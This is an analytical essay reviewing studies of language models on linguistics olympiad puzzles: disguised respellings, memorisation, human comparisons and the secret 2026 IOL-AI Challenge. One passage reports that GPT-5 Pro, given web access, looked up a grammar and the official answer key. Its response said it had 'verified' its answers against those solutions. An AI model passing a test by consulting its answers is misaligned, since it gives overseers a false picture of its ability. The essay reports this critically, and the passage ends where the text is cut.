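The largest losses were on Japanese and Finnish, at 59 points each, and Italian, at 57. Scores on the original puzzles cannot exceed 100%, so a 59-point loss is at least 59% of the original score. The models therefore owed most of their score on these puzzles to something other than the examples. The losses were smallest on Tadaksahak, a language of Mali, and Navajo, where some disguised versions raised the score.

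Khouja and colleagues use a language's number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text a model has seen in it. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, both open and proprietary models scored higher on the original puzzles when the language had more speakers. Scores on the disguised puzzles showed no clear relationship with the number of speakers. This is good evidence that the disguise works, because there is no particular reason why a puzzle on a major language should be easier to reason about than one on a small language.

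The final version uses newer models and instead compares the size of the gap with the number of people who speak the language. The gap is wider for languages with more speakers, and this relationship is statistically clear at UKLO's two hardest levels, for both reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) and general-purpose ones. Khouja and colleagues suggest that models rely on knowledge of the language when they can't reason their way to an answer. That seems plausible, and it would also explain why the relationship is weaker on easy puzzles, which a strong model can solve whether or not it knows the language.

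The number of speakers is sometimes a poor guide to how much a model has seen of a language. Finnish has only about five million speakers, but it has much more text online than many languages with far more speakers. Old English has no speakers, but plenty of people have written about it. Cases like these probably make the relationship between speaker numbers and scores look weaker, and a direct count of the text in each language might show a stronger one.

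### Answers given without the examples

The no-context test is another way to estimate what models already know. Khouja and colleagues ran it on two older models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using up to 30 disguised versions of each puzzle. With the example data removed, the models got the following percentages right.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, disguised | Llama, original | Llama, disguised |
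|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 13.9% | 16% | 8% | 19% | 11% |
| Single character | 14% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 62% | 31% | 19% | 49% |
| Everything else | 71.6% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 2% | 5% | 3% |

The "Everything else" row is the most informative because its answers are mostly words and phrases that are hard to guess. GPT-4o got 7% of these right on the original puzzles and 1% on the disguised ones. One of its correct answers was *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales", which it produced without seeing any of the puzzle's Welsh examples. The striking result in the yes-or-no row comes from only about six answers, or 0.6% of the original set.

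Newer models get more right without the examples. When Majmudar and Filatova removed the examples from their 53 undisguised UKLO puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 15%, GPT-5.4 17% and Gemini 3 Flash 27%. Gemini scored 73% with the examples, so it kept more than a third of its score without them. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because the set contains only Rosetta Stone puzzles and many are on well-documented languages such as Swedish, Turkish, Welsh and Bulgarian. People who have seen the *Star Wars* films could also solve the puzzle on Yodaspeak, Yoda's English, without examples.

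The no-context score doesn't measure knowledge that helps only when the model has the examples, such as knowledge of a related language. The respelling interferes with this knowledge too, which is an advantage over removing the examples.

Majmudar and Filatova's other test, in which they delete a single important example, gives more ambiguous results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% on the Welsh puzzle and 86% on the Turkish one, both before and after the deletion. This could mean that it was translating from its own knowledge, but its score on Yidiny, an Australian language with very little text, also stayed the same, at 92%. An unchanged score can mean that the model knows the language, remembers the puzzle, rebuilt the missing word from its parts, or had already got the affected question wrong.

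Knowledge of a language doesn't always improve the score. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* describes a puzzle on the Georgian alphabet in which the expected answer to one question was *Sakartvelo*, the Georgian name for Georgia. GPT-4o gave that answer, but o1 answered "Georgia". Spelling out the letters gives only *Sakartvelo*, so o1 must have used what it already knew about the country.

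### Unpublished puzzles show the same drop

Disguising the 82 puzzles interferes with memorised solutions as well as with knowledge of the language, so the gap in scores reflects both. The five UKLO 2025 problems that Khouja and colleagues obtained before publication help to separate the two effects. None of the models could have memorised these problems, but every model still did worse on the disguised versions.

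| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

The average fell from 19% to 13%, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation for the gap on the older puzzles. The sizes of the individual drops are very uncertain because there are only five problems and no margins of error, and o3-mini's two-point drop could easily be chance. The comparison can't show how much memorisation contributed to the main results, since the 2025 problems are harder and about different languages. It also doesn't rule out that the respelling itself makes puzzles harder, even for a solver with no relevant knowledge.

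### Unfamiliar letter sequences

Respelling could hurt a model through tokenisation. Language models read text as tokens, chunks of letters that occur often in ordinary writing. A model might receive *evsiz* as *ev* and *siz*, the word for "home" and the ending, but receive the respelled *ovsuz* as *ovs* and *uz*, which hides the boundary between word and ending. The model would then find the disguised puzzle harder even if it knew no Turkish.

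Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, an open model that the Canadian company Cohere trained on 23 languages. They broke up the chunks in two ways, by putting a dash between all the letters and by making each character a separate token.

| How the model received the puzzle's language | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
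| One character per token | 5.3% | 3.5% |

The disguised score fell slightly when the chunks were broken up, but it should have risen if badly placed token boundaries were the main problem. Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the gap.

I would instead say the gap almost disappeared with the dashes, shrinking from 3.7 points to 0.6.

The original score fell nearly to the level of the disguised one, so familiar chunks may account for much of Aya's advantage on the original puzzles. Khouja and colleagues accept that familiar spelling helps and treat it as part of the model's prior knowledge. Counting it as knowledge is fair where a model has learned what *siz* means, but less so where a familiar chunk is merely easier to process. The experiment is also weak evidence about GPT-5. Aya got fewer than one answer in ten right even under the best conditions, and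 the altered input produced about 290 unusable responses out of 10,765, compared with 32 for the standard input.

### A trial with human solvers

Khouja and colleagues also tested how the respelling affects people. They recruited 172 adults online who spoke only English and had at least an undergraduate degree. A randomly chosen half received an original puzzle and the rest a disguised one, and everyone had between 30 and 45 minutes to work on it. The six puzzles came from UKLO's two easiest levels, meant for children aged 10 to 14. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions, a fall of 5.7 points.

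The size of the fall in participants' scores is uncertain. After adjusting for which puzzle each person received, Khouja and colleagues estimate that scores fell by 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to no fall (p = 0.059). A one-sided test on the ranking of the scores gives p = 0.041. Leaving out 26 participants who may have cheated or who gave unusable answers hardly changes the estimate. Only half of the participants scored better than random guessing, so many of the scores contain little information about how people solve these puzzles.

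It is not clear why the disguised versions were harder. Two IOL medallists checked a sample and found the same reasoning steps still solved the puzzles, although one thought the unfamiliar look made them marginally harder. People given disguised puzzles spent somewhat less time on them, so they may have given up sooner. Some may also have lost hints from English. The original puzzle on Umbrian, an extinct language of Italy, included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban".

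The main text of the paper reports that the models' average score fell by 8.6 points on the same six puzzles, and describes the fall for reasoning models as "on par with humans (5.8%)". The appendix, which also breaks the results down by puzzle, gives a larger fall of 12.8 points for all models, starting from much lower scores. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the appendix may use an older set of models.

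| Language | People, original | People, disguised | Models, original | Models, disguised | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri (Australia) | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Ligurian (Italy) | 22.9% | 24.8% | 44.8% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
| Umbrian (ancient Italy) | 18.7% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Tariana (Brazil) | 7.1% | 0% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Amele (Papua New Guinea) | 15.0% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
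| Kabyle (Algeria) | 27.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 19.6% | 5.0% |

The models' scores fell most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, where people's scores didn't fall at all, and least on Kabyle and Amele, where people's scores fell most. If both drops came from the same difficulty with strange spelling, we would expect people and models to struggle with the same puzzles. However, each human figure comes from only 13 to 15 people, and both groups of people scored below random guessing on Ligurian. The models' scores on Amele were also already low, so they had little room to fall. The contrast is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the models lost the use of prior knowledge of the languages, which the human solvers never had.

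### How much of the gap is the cost of strange spelling?

If unfamiliar spelling lowered the models' scores as much as it lowered people's, it would account for about half of the 11-point gap, leaving about five points for knowledge and memorisation. The human trial is uncertain enough that spelling could account for anything from none of the gap to all of it. The human figure also may not apply to models, because it comes from untrained adults on easy puzzles. Odd-looking words don't discourage a model as they might a person, but the way a model processes text may make them harder for it than for a person.

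The differences between languages are more informative than the average. A loss of about six points from the changed spelling, or even twelve, is far too small to explain the losses of 57 to 59 points on Japanese, Finnish and Italian, so the models must have relied heavily on what they already knew for those puzzles. For little-known languages, the changed spelling could well account for most of the gap. This would also explain why reasoning models lost no more than people did on the six puzzles in the trial. Khouja and colleagues had avoided languages that participants could put through Google Translate, and the models probably knew less about the languages chosen instead.

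A single correction, such as taking 11 points off every model's score, would be misleading because it would take too little off a score on Italian and probably too much off one on Tadaksahak. The right correction also depends on the model, because a newer one may have learned more languages but also depend less on that knowledge.

*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) takes a related approach that avoids comparing familiar text with unfamiliar text. It replaces some of the tokens in a set of examples. In one version, a given token always has the same replacement, so a model can learn the code. In the other, the replacement changes at random each time. Both versions look equally strange, so the difference between the scores measures how much the model learned from the examples. Applied to an olympiad puzzle, this method would show how much of the score on the disguised puzzle depends on consistent patterns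 in the data, but not how much of the original score came from knowing the language. It would therefore complement the respelling test rather than replace it.

### Memorisation can survive the disguise

Even the score on disguised puzzles may include some memorised answers. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Khouja and colleagues simulated a leak of their benchmark by training two small Llama models on some of the disguised puzzles, then tested them on new respellings of the same questions. Scores rose by 32 points for the smaller model and 38 for the larger one.

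Most of this improvement came from questions whose answers stay the same after respelling, such as those asking for a translation into English. Scores rose by about 60 points on those questions, and by 6 and 17 points on questions where respelling changed the answer. The models hardly improved on puzzles that had not been in the training data, so the training had not made them noticeably better at solving puzzles in general.

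A model that has memorised UKLO's published solutions could benefit in the same way. The experiment exaggerates this risk because its models trained directly on near-copies of the test questions. Even so, a score on disguised puzzles is most reliable as evidence of reasoning when the answers are in the respelled language.

### The worst-case score

Averages can hide inconsistency. A model that gets a question right in three respellings and wrong in the other three has the same average as one that always gets half of its parts right. Khouja and colleagues therefore also report a worst-case score, which counts only the version of each question on which the model did worst. In symbols, the score for a question with *m* parts is

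worst case = (1/*m*) × the smallest number of parts correct in any version,

and they average this over questions and puzzles as before. GPT-5 again comes first, but with only 29%, compared with its average of 48% on the disguised puzzles. Khouja and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models' reasoning is brittle.

A low worst-case score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on already knowing the language, because the score also penalises random mistakes. Suppose a solver understands the rule perfectly but sometimes slips, so it gets a one-part question right 80% of the time, independently in each version. Its chance of getting all six versions right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Its average score is then 80% and its worst-case score is 26%, even though the spelling made no difference.

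The penalty is smaller for questions with several parts, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The questions in this benchmark average about six parts. With six independent parts, the 80% solver would have a worst-case score of about 58%. A solver with a 48% chance on every part, which matches GPT-5's average score, would get about 23%. GPT-5's actual 29% is a little higher, as expected, because some questions will be easy for it in every version and others impossible. Random error could therefore account for the whole fall from 48% to 29%.

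A fairer test of brittleness would compare the model's worst result over six attempts at the same disguised version with its worst result over six different versions. Only the additional drop with different versions would be due to the change of spelling.

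## How do models do on puzzles that had not been published?

In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 8 of 98 answers right on a new olympiad problem without web access. With web access it got most of them right, and in one run it checked its work against the official solutions. A year later Claude Opus 4.8 reached a gold-medal score on five problems that no model could have trained on. The second test is far better than the first, but it is still somewhat unclear how much Opus's prior knowledge of the five languages helped.

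### GPT-5 Pro and the Camling problem

*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* reports the first trial, which yongzx (2025), a PhD student, ran shortly after the IOL finished on 27 July 2025. The trial used the first two parts of a team contest problem on Camling, a language of Nepal. In these parts, solvers match Camling forms with their meanings, and the answers are letters, which makes them easy to check. Solvers can do some of the matching by counting. Three of the English phrases involve combing and three of the Camling forms contain *-khi-*, while four phrases involve telling and four forms contain *lod-*. The remaining form, *tyoku*, must be the one about seeing.

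GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it is very unlikely to have trained on a problem from late July. But the solutions were already online, and GPT-5 Pro searched the web unless the prompt told it not to. When told not to search, it got five answers right in the first part and three in the second. When it did search, it found a document with tables of Camling verb endings and used them to identify the forms. Its response to the second part included the claim "Verified against the official IOL 2025 Team Contest solutions".

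Web access therefore let the model read a grammar and check an answer key, both easier tasks, instead of solving the puzzle. It still got six of the ten questions on Camling's South-East dialect wrong, and these made up most of its errors. That dialect has even fewer speakers than the rest of Camling.

The score of 8 is weak evidence of the model's ability at these puzzles. One person ran the trial, using two parts of one problem that the IOL had set for a team of four students. The model also had to read screenshots, because copying the text garbled the Camling forms. To check whether it could read them, yongzx gave it screenshots of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three and part of a fourth, so it could evidently read images well enough for mathematics. But a reader can usually correct a misread letter in an English sentence from context, which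 is much harder in an unfamiliar verb form. The 98 answers are also not independent tests, because confusing two verb stems in a matching task makes several answers wrong at once.

The model could have searched the web despite an instruction not to, but that would only have raised its score. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. yongzx concluded that GPT-5 Pro had no chance of a gold medal and probably none of a bronze, but students win those medals in the individual contest, which has five problems and gives marks for explanations. The student teams' average score on the same two parts would have been a better comparison.

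Even without web access, a model may have seen a problem in training if the problem came out before training ended. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested models on 2024 IOL problems that they called "unseen", although they had taken both the problems and the solutions from the IOL's website. Their models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out in 2025 and could have been trained on those pages.

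### Keeping the 2026 problems secret

The IOL-AI Challenge, which Sánchez and colleagues reported in August 2026, ruled out this kind of leak by using problems that were still confidential. IOL members converted the five problems for the 2026 individual contest into a machine-readable format that separated the data, questions and expected answers. The challenge ran for a month and closed on the day the olympiad began.

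The organisers state that none of them had seen the problems. That can't be literally true of all of them, because the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2026) lists five of the challenge report's eleven authors as editors. One of the five, Dan-Mircea Mirea, also wrote the Yélî Dnye problem. This gave the models no advantage, but it means that some of the people presenting the problems as a good test of reasoning had helped to make them.

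The competition drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. Each team submitted a model and a script, which the organisers ran offline on a single Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor, for at most 30 minutes. The organisers set these limits to encourage open research and to prevent teams from using the largest commercial models. The biggest model they managed to run under these limits had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. During the month, teams could see their scores on only some of the questions, so they could not tune their entries to all of them.

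Some teams trained their models further on past olympiad puzzles, but this didn't improve results. Neither did retrieval, in which relevant stored text is fetched for the model to read. Both results fit the claim that the puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but the models were small and may have been too weak to benefit. The winning entry used the same model as the organisers' best attempt, so its advantage came from how the team ran the model and handled its output.

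Sánchez and colleagues also tested existing models without the limits on hardware and time. They set the reasoning effort and maximum output length as high as they could. In the prompt, they told each model that the problem contained all the necessary information, and asked for the answers and an explanation of the rules. The researchers had refined their prompts on *Linguini*, whose puzzles are public, so they did not need to use the new puzzles for that.

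Most of these models, including Opus, Gemini and GPT, ran on commercial services rather than on the sealed machines. The settings that Sánchez and colleagues list for them include no search tool, so a company keeping the questions was a greater risk than a model looking up the answers. They left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it requires data retention. The need to keep the puzzles secret therefore limited which models they could test, and another model of the time might have beaten the gold-medal score.

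### How the jury marked the answers

The jury marked five sets of answers. They included those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the highest automatic scores, and two competition entries, the winner and the one that finished eleventh. The eleventh-placed entry gave structured explanations, whereas many of the entries ranked between them repeated the same sentence or filled in a template.

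The fifth set combined the answers of four mid-size open models, which anyone can download. For each question, the organisers compared the four models' answers with the official solution and kept the best one. This method requires the solutions, which a real test would not provide, so the result is an upper limit on what the four models could achieve together.

Jurors received the solutions as PDFs that did not show which model had produced them. They used the marking schemes they had prepared for the students. At least two people marked each problem, as at the olympiad. They settled most disagreements in writing and left a couple to the jury chair.

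The jurors did not know which model had written each set of answers, but they knew that a machine had. They marked the five sets remotely in the week after the olympiad, separately from the students' papers. Because the models' style was recognisable, mixing their papers with the students' would have hidden little unless someone had also rewritten them in a student's style. A juror who expected little from a machine, or was impressed by one, could have marked a borderline explanation differently, though the detailed marking schemes left less room for this than marking by overall impression would have.

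The table sets the jury's marks beside the contestants' averages, from the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Average Scores*. Each problem is worth 20 points.

| Problem | Contestants' average | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Four open models combined | Competition winner | Eleventh-placed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Alaskan Yup'ik | 7.7 | 18.5 | 13 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
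| Yélî Dnye | 6.1 | 10.5 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Iquito | 8.3 | 15.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sakurabiat | 8.9 | 19 | 13 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Komnzo | 5.9 | 16 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 36.9 | 79.5 | 60.5 | 20.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The lowest score that earned a gold medal was 70.0 points, compared with 58.4 for silver and 35.3 for an honourable mention. According to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026), the jury gave out 14 gold medals, 30 silver, 40 bronze and 44 honourable mentions, so an honourable mention put a contestant in the top half of the field. Opus would have come fourth among the 255 contestants, and Gemini would have won silver. The combined open models scored well below the cutoff for an honourable mention, and the two competition entries would have been in the bottom 5%.

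Gemini's silver is less secure than Opus's gold. Gemini cleared the silver cutoff by 2.1 points, and a slightly different run or a stricter juror could have put it below. Opus cleared the gold cutoff by 9.5 points, nearly half the value of a problem.

Opus also doesn't seem to have had an unusually lucky run. The organisers picked the two top scorers for the jury, which tends to favour models that happened to do well that day. However, the run that the jury marked had an automatic score of 61.0 before the organisers tidied up the format of its answers, and Opus averaged 60.1 over three runs in a later experiment, also without the tidying.

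GPT-5 Pro's result from a year earlier can't be used to measure progress between the two tests, because the problems, format and marking were all different and GPT-5 Pro had to work from pictures of the text. OpenAI's model in the 2026 comparison, GPT 5.6 Sol, had the third-highest automatic score, but the jury did not mark its answers.

### What the models already knew

Secrecy kept the puzzles' solutions out of the models' training data, but not other information about the five languages. To check whether such knowledge helped, Sánchez and colleagues searched the web for text about the languages, tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and removed the languages' names and background from the problems. They concluded that prior knowledge "does not significantly help" the models, but their evidence better supports the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that it "does not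 determine success".

The web search found the most material on Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, the two languages that appear in the public collections of web text. Their English Wikipedia articles are also the most detailed of the five. Glottolog, a catalogue of languages and works about them, lists 50 to 60 items each for Yup'ik and Iquito. The models did well on Yup'ik, but Opus and Gemini both did worst on Yélî Dnye, so web presence does not seem to have decided the results.

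This comparison has only five data points, and some problems are harder than others. Comparing Opus's scores with the contestants' averages roughly corrects for difficulty. Opus beat the average contestant by 10.8 points on Yup'ik, about 10 on both Sakurabiat and Komnzo, 7.2 on Iquito and 4.4 on Yélî Dnye. These margins still have no clear relationship with the amount of text online in each language.

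Public collections of web text also don't show exactly what a company has used for training. In *LingGym* (2025), a benchmark made from reference grammars whose source files are on GitHub, all the models beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options even when they saw only the raw sentences, with no translations or grammatical notes. Larger models did better. *LingGym* treats this as a sign that the models had seen the languages in training. A model may therefore learn something from a published grammar about a language that hardly appears elsewhere on the web.

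### Multiple-choice questions

For the second check, Sánchez and colleagues gave nine models 33 questions about the background of the five languages, such as which island Yélî Dnye is spoken on, whether Iquito has tones and how many speakers Sakurabiat has. They also gave the models 40 vocabulary questions, which asked which of four forms was a real word in the language. Guessing would get 25% right on either set.

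| Model | Background | Real words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 90.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9% | 67.5% |
| Inkling | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 52.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 90.9% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| Command A+ | 72.7% | 37.5% |

Opus was by far the best at the puzzles, but it came seventh of the nine models on the average of the two sets of questions. Kimi K2.6 did better than Opus on both sets and much worse on the puzzles. So differences in this sort of knowledge do not explain why Opus did best on the puzzles.

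Knowledge may still have helped. Across the nine models, the average score on the questions has a correlation of 0.38 with the automatic puzzle score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.8. Sánchez and colleagues rightly warn against treating the correlation as causal, since a stronger model will probably both have memorised more and reason better.

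The questions also do not closely match the knowledge a solver needs. Knowing that about 13 people speak Sakurabiat does not help a solver work out its words for relatives. The vocabulary questions are more relevant, but they test whether a model can recognise a word, not whether it knows what the word means. Some of the wrong options are scrambled letters, such as *zsmawmk* for Komnzo, and others are words from one of the other puzzles, so a model could rule out many of them by appearance alone. None of the three checks tested models on the actual puzzle questions without the context.

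### Removing the language's name

The third check comes closest to measuring an effect on the puzzles themselves. Sánchez and colleagues removed each language's name and background information from the problems, then ran seven models on them three times each. The scores below are the geometric mean of exact match and chrF, calculated on unedited answers. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Model | With name and background | Without | Change | 95% interval for the change |
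|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1 | 57.2 | −3.0 | −15.2 to +10.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 50.2 | −5.6 | −16.2 to +3.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.2 | 39.5 | −0.7 | −16.9 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4 | 46.8 | +7.4 | −11.0 to +28.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 38.0 | 26.3 | −11.7 | −23.3 to +0.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25.4 | 26.7 | +1.2 | −19.8 to +18.2 |
| Command A+ | 14.0 | 8.0 | −5.9 | −18.0 to +3.3 |

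The models lost about 2.6 points on average. Every interval includes zero, so Sánchez and colleagues call the loss not significant. But the experiment was too small to distinguish a substantial effect from none. The intervals allow for a loss of 15 points for Opus, a quarter of its score, and 16 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Khouja and colleagues found a loss of 11 points when they respelled older puzzles, and a loss of that size would fall within the interval, or at its very edge, for all seven models here.

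Averaging over the seven models gives narrower intervals for some of the languages.

| Language | Change | 95% interval | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yélî Dnye | −5.8 | −9.9 to −1.9 | 6 of 7 |
| Komnzo | −3.8 | −10.9 to +4.0 | 5 of 7 |
| Sakurabiat | −1.0 | −7.0 to +4.0 | 3 of 7 |
| Yup'ik | +0.3 | −9.7 to +9.8 | 3 of 7 |
| Iquito | +0.9 | −3.7 to +5.6 | 3 of 7 |

Yélî Dnye is the only language with a clear loss, because its name gives a clue to one of the puzzle's questions. Solvers can work out from the examples that *nkéli* marks foreign things. *Mbwaa* is "water", *nkéli mbwaa* is "alcoholic drink", and *nkéli pi* is a European person. One question asks for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, but *dnye* appears in the language's name and not in the examples. A solver who notices this can guess that *dnye* means "language", and a note about British and Australian rule in the region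 suggests that the foreign language is English.

Solvers need the same name for another answer, the translation of "Rossel Island" into Yélî Dnye. The examples contain no word for the island, but according to the background note, people speak the language there, so the answer is almost certainly *Yélî*.

Removing the name and the background therefore removed part of the puzzle's data, so a solver with no outside knowledge would have lost marks too. Each of the two questions is one of seven in its translation task, so together they could account for most or all of the 5.8-point loss. The one statistically clear result is not evidence that the models relied on prior knowledge of Yélî Dnye, and the paper's conclusion still holds on this point.

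The other four results have a different weakness, because a model may still recognise a language from its words. The Yup'ik problem still contains *qasgulek*, "ribbon seal", and *nat'rarkaq*, "sole material for skin boots", and the English translations alone suggest the Arctic. GPT 5.6 Sol picked out the real word in three-quarters of the vocabulary questions, so it might well identify some of these languages without their names. The experiment measures how much a model gains from being told the language's name. If the model can already identify the language, that gain will be close to zero, however much it knows about the language.

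The open models' written reasoning shows that they tried to use outside knowledge. On Sakurabiat, they referred to the kinship systems of the Tupian family, to which the language belongs. On Yélî Dnye, they considered patterns from Papuan and Austronesian languages, even though the problem describes the language as a possible isolate (a language with no known relatives). This may not have helped them, and a wrong comparison can mislead. The companies behind Opus, Gemini and GPT don't disclose their models' full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether these models, which did best, also tried to use outside knowledge.

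Respelling the words, as Khouja and colleagues did with their five unpublished UKLO problems, would have been a stronger test. This should work for the Iquito and Komnzo problems. The Yup'ik problem would be much harder to disguise, because it is about how spelling relates to pronunciation, and its phonetic transcriptions describe real sounds.

### Could prior knowledge account for the gold medal?

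Prior knowledge could most plausibly have helped with the Yup'ik problem. Solvers have to work out which syllables are stressed and how the consonants and vowels change, in two dialects. Linguists have described the sounds of Yup'ik at length, and a model that remembered such a description could apply it to new words. Opus scored 18.5 out of 20, but its explanations could have combined remembered rules with rules it found in the data, and the name-removal experiment can't separate the two.

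Models may also have learned about Komnzo in training, because it had already featured in olympiad puzzles with published solutions. Kocmi and colleagues turned the 2024 puzzle into test questions in 15 languages and released them, which put more copies in circulation. Christian Döhler, the linguist who advised on the 2026 problem, had put a collection of Komnzo texts online in 2021. Opus scored 16 on the 2026 problem, while contestants averaged 5.9. Judging by the jury's marks, this problem seems to have been easier for models than for students, relative to the other four. But the students also had access to the old puzzles, and their average was slightly lower than the 6.5 that contestants averaged on Komnzo in 2024.

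Memory is a much less likely explanation for Opus's best result, 19 out of 20 on Sakurabiat. In this problem, the solver has to match ten people, A to J, to ten numbered positions in a family tree, using as clues the words that family members use for one another.

1. Rosalina calls A *ãsi*, A calls Luzia *ãsi*, and both F and I call G *ãsi*. Luzia is in the oldest generation and Rosalina in the youngest, so *ãsi* is probably "mother".
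2. F and I therefore have the same mother. I calls F *okwa*, which suggests "brother".
3. A calls B *okwa* too. Luzia calls B *omẽpit*, the word G uses for F and I, her own children. B is therefore a child of Luzia, like A, so B is A's brother.
4. D calls F *okwa*, but D is not F's sister. B calls D *otak*, the word Elias uses for his daughter A, so D is B's daughter. F's mother G calls Elias *abitop*, as his son H does, so G is B's sister. The word *okwa* therefore also covers a woman's male cousin, here the son of her father's sister.

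The solver has to continue in this way until everyone has a place, then put the youngest generation in order of birth and fill in six missing descriptions. A model that already knew the Sakurabiat kinship terms would have an advantage, but it couldn't look up G's place in this particular tree in any grammar or dictionary, and there are more than 3.6 million ways to put ten people in ten places.

Prior knowledge of the languages might have made the difference between gold and silver for Opus, but it is very unlikely to explain how Opus got into the top half of the field. If Opus had done only as well as the average contestant on Yup'ik and Komnzo, its total would have fallen from 79.5 to 58.6, just enough for silver. Doing the same for Yélî Dnye, the other language with a noticeable presence on the web, would bring the total down to 54.2, below silver but still far above the honourable-mention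 cutoff. This is a harsh assumption, since it attributes everything Opus scored above the contestants' average on three of the five problems to prior knowledge.

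## Do models work out the rules of the language?

Language models seem to infer some of a puzzle's rules, but often infer different ones from one attempt to the next. Even the two models that reached medal scores at the 2026 IOL missed general patterns that some students found.

A solver has to infer the rules and then apply them, and can go wrong at either step. In the made-up language where *mikari suto* means "the dogs sleep", someone who writes *lanu suto* for "the birds sleep" may have missed the plural ending *-ri*, or may have noticed it and forgotten to add it. Even someone who correctly writes *lanuri suto* may have copied the pattern of one example without forming a rule that would help with the next question.

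Most benchmarks mark only the answers, so they can't separate the two steps. Stefanova and Georgiev propose that experts also mark the model's explanation, and they combine the two marks as

score = 0.7 × answers + 0.3 × reasoning,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score hides the distinction again. A model with perfect answers and no valid reasoning would score 0.7, the same as one with perfect reasoning and 57% of the answers. The separate marks are more useful. Stefanova and Georgiev cite a study of number systems by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which models often gave correct answers without inferring the operation behind them, such as multiplication in a language that counts in twenties.

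Few studies mark the rules that models produce, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from comparing repeated attempts at the same puzzle and from changing how much of the solution is included in the puzzle.

### Thirty-two attempts at each question

In *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?* (2026), Garnham and Shareghi had three models attempt the same puzzles 32 times. They used one respelling of each of the 82 disguised UKLO puzzles in *LingOly-TOO* so they could compare answers across attempts. The puzzles have 1,005 question parts, and only an exact match counted as correct. To encourage varied attempts, they set the models' randomness high and shuffled the data rows in the 46 puzzles where the order hardly matters.

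The models were DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Google's fast Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the scores below are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what AI can do now.

| Method | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 attempts | 29.9% | 23.4% | 12.8% |
| Most common answer | 35.5% | 31.2% | 16.6% |
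| A model picks the best answer | 32.2% | 29.2% | 13.9% |
| A model ranks the answers | 33.0% | 21.8% | 13.4% |
| Most common answer if over half agree, otherwise the ranking | 36.1% | 26.4% | 14.6% |
| Full method: rules first, then the most common answer | 34.8% | 36.5% | 17.7% |
| At least one attempt correct | 58.3% | 54.6% | 38.0% |

Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from a model's repeated attempts, improved every model's score. It helps when a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if most of its answers are wrong. It can't supply a rule that the model didn't find in any attempt. Most of the benefit came from the first 16 attempts.

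R1 found the right answer at least once for 58.3% of the question parts, but voting picked it for only 35.5%. Garnham and Shareghi conclude that the models can solve most of the questions and that the main problem is consistency. That is probably too generous, because by their own count 266 of the 1,005 parts have a limited set of possible answers, and someone who guesses at random among four options 32 times will almost certainly pick the right one at least once. Lucky guesses could account for much of Llama's 38%.

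The models also differed in how consistent their answers were. R1 was the most likely to give the correct answer all 32 times, and Gemini was the most likely to give the same wrong answer every time. A model that repeats a wrong answer could be applying a wrong rule or using a shortcut, such as copying the most similar example. Llama rarely gave the same answer in more than a quarter of its attempts.

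### Asking a model to judge the answers

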